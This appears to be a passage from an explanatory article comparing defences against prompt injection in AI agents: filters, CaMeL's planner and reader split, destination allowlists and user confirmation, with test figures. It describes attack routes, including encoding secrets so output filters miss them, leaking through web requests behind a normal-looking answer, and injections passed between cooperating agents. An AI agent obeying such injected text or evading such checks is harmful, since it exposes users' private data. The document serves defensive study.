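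PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, also removed text the agent needed, so it completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. PIGuard was weakest when the user let a document determine the agent's actions, for instance by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. Attacks then succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the task in full.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters of this kind usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could defeat 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

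Software can also search outgoing messages for the secret. Rahman and Kim's simplest filter blocked the secret in plain text, but when attacks had gpt-4o encode it first, the filter lowered the leak rate only from 56.7% to 50.0%. A better version decoded messages before searching them. It stopped every leak that used an encoding it was built to handle, but 33.3% of attacks using other encodings still leaked the secret. Checking only what the agent tells its user is weaker still. In the *Silent Egress* (2026) experiments, such checks missed 95% of successful leaks, which happened through web requests while the visible answer looked normal.

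### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models in 2023. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines that idea with older methods for tracking where data goes, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

Suppose Nora asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's newsletter and send the summary to a colleague. A planner model sees only her request and writes a short program that finds the newsletter, gets a summary and sends it to the colleague. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. An injection in the newsletter can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that emails bank details to a stranger, because the planner never sees the newsletter.

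This split alone can still leak data if the plan already includes a message to an outsider. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the agent has to answer an email. The injection makes the reader quote private notes in its answer, and the program sends the answer as planned. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data and checks the labels before every tool call. In the example, this check stops the message, but the notes still leak if the attacker can see the contents of the refused request.

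CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested. No attack succeeded in the banking or workplace-chat tasks on any of the five models, and fewer than 6% succeeded in the travel tasks. CaMeL also reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 40 of 57 ordinary tasks without a defence and 23 with CaMeL. Almost all of the loss was in workplace chat, where the number of completed tasks fell from 20 to 5. Many of those tasks require reading a message or web page before deciding what to do, which is difficult for CaMeL because its planner can't read either.

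ROPE, a newer design that also tracks the origin of data, lowered performance on the same tasks by at most seven percentage points but let more attacks through. *AutoDojo* and ROPE share some authors, so an independent test would be useful.

CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on teams of agents running on five models. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

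In a separate test, the same researchers ran 949 attack cases on each model. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 1.5% to zero for Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test was too easy to show whether CaMeL would help it.

The few attacks that still succeeded exploited the way agents passed text to each other. In a demonstration, one CaMeL agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database that also contained an injection. A coordinating agent put the retrieved text into its instructions to a third agent, whose planner treated all of it as trusted. The third agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass outside text through a separate channel, which lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points on average. They had turned off CaMeL's rules about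 who may receive which data, and those rules might have blocked the email.

The split is harder to apply to agents that control a computer, because the planner has to prepare for screens it will never see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appeared. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still mislead the agent while it followed the plan, for instance with a fake cookie notice that led to a malicious site. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters or prompt changes.

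### Limiting where data may go

Rahman and Kim's list contained one trusted destination. Lists in real products are longer, and one bad entry is enough to let data out. Willison has collected several examples. The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google address where anyone can create a form that stores what it receives. The default list in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public service for recording web requests. Salesforce's Agentforce still had a domain on its trusted list after the domain's registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data.

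ChatGPT has to open pages all over the web, so limiting it to a short list of trusted sites would make it much less useful. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that a trusted site can redirect a request to an untrusted one. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. If OpenAI's web crawler hasn't already found the address, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

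The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a user's secret. OpenAI applies the check to web pages and images, and to navigation in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research.

Johann Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that the check can't stop every leak, because the choice of which indexed page to open can itself carry data, as in the ZombieAgent attack. He suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to spell out anything with repeated letters. He also warns that the check protects only products whose developers remember to use it.

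A similar rule from Anthropic lets Claude open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned. The rule used to also allow links found on pages Claude had already opened, which made the July 2026 attack on Claude possible (Willison, 2026).

### Asking the user

When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, OpenAI either blocks the request or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. A user who reads the warning can stop a leak that every other defence missed. But OpenAI notes that people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through warnings without thinking. It gives no figures on how often users catch a leak, so this defence is the hardest of the five to assess.

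Vendors can show fewer warnings by exempting actions that look harmless, but they may misjudge which actions are harmless. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, could email its own user without approval. Willison reports that these emails could contain images from outside sites, which leaked data to an attacker when the user opened the message. The leaked data could include working download links to the user's files.

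### Can training be enough?

Some evidence suggests that training is making these attacks impractical. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that its link check handles the rest. Willison (2026) also credits training for the failure of the 6,000 attempts on Fernando Irarrázaval's assistant.

Willison nevertheless wants limits that do not depend on the model. He argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% that works. Rahman and Kim also favour controls that don't require the model to recognise an attack.

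OpenAI's position is closer to Willison's than its confidence in training suggests. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds because some callers will deceive the worker. Anthropic also combines training with safeguards, and its browser tests reached zero successful attacks only with those safeguards on. The practical disagreement is whether a well-trained model without firm limits is safe enough to trust with private data.

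The test results support firm limits where the data is valuable. A low failure rate can result from a weak attacker as well as a strong model, as tests of Claude Opus 5 with the stronger version of Shade showed. Limits also failed in the Superhuman and Salesforce cases, but a programmer can find and correct a bad entry on a list, whereas nobody can list every wording that a model might obey.

How much a limit hinders an assistant depends on its work. An assistant that sends invoices to known clients loses little from a fixed list of recipients, but a coding agent that downloads software from many sites would lose much more from a similar restriction. For coding agents, Willison recommends using only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, to limit the damage if they are stolen.
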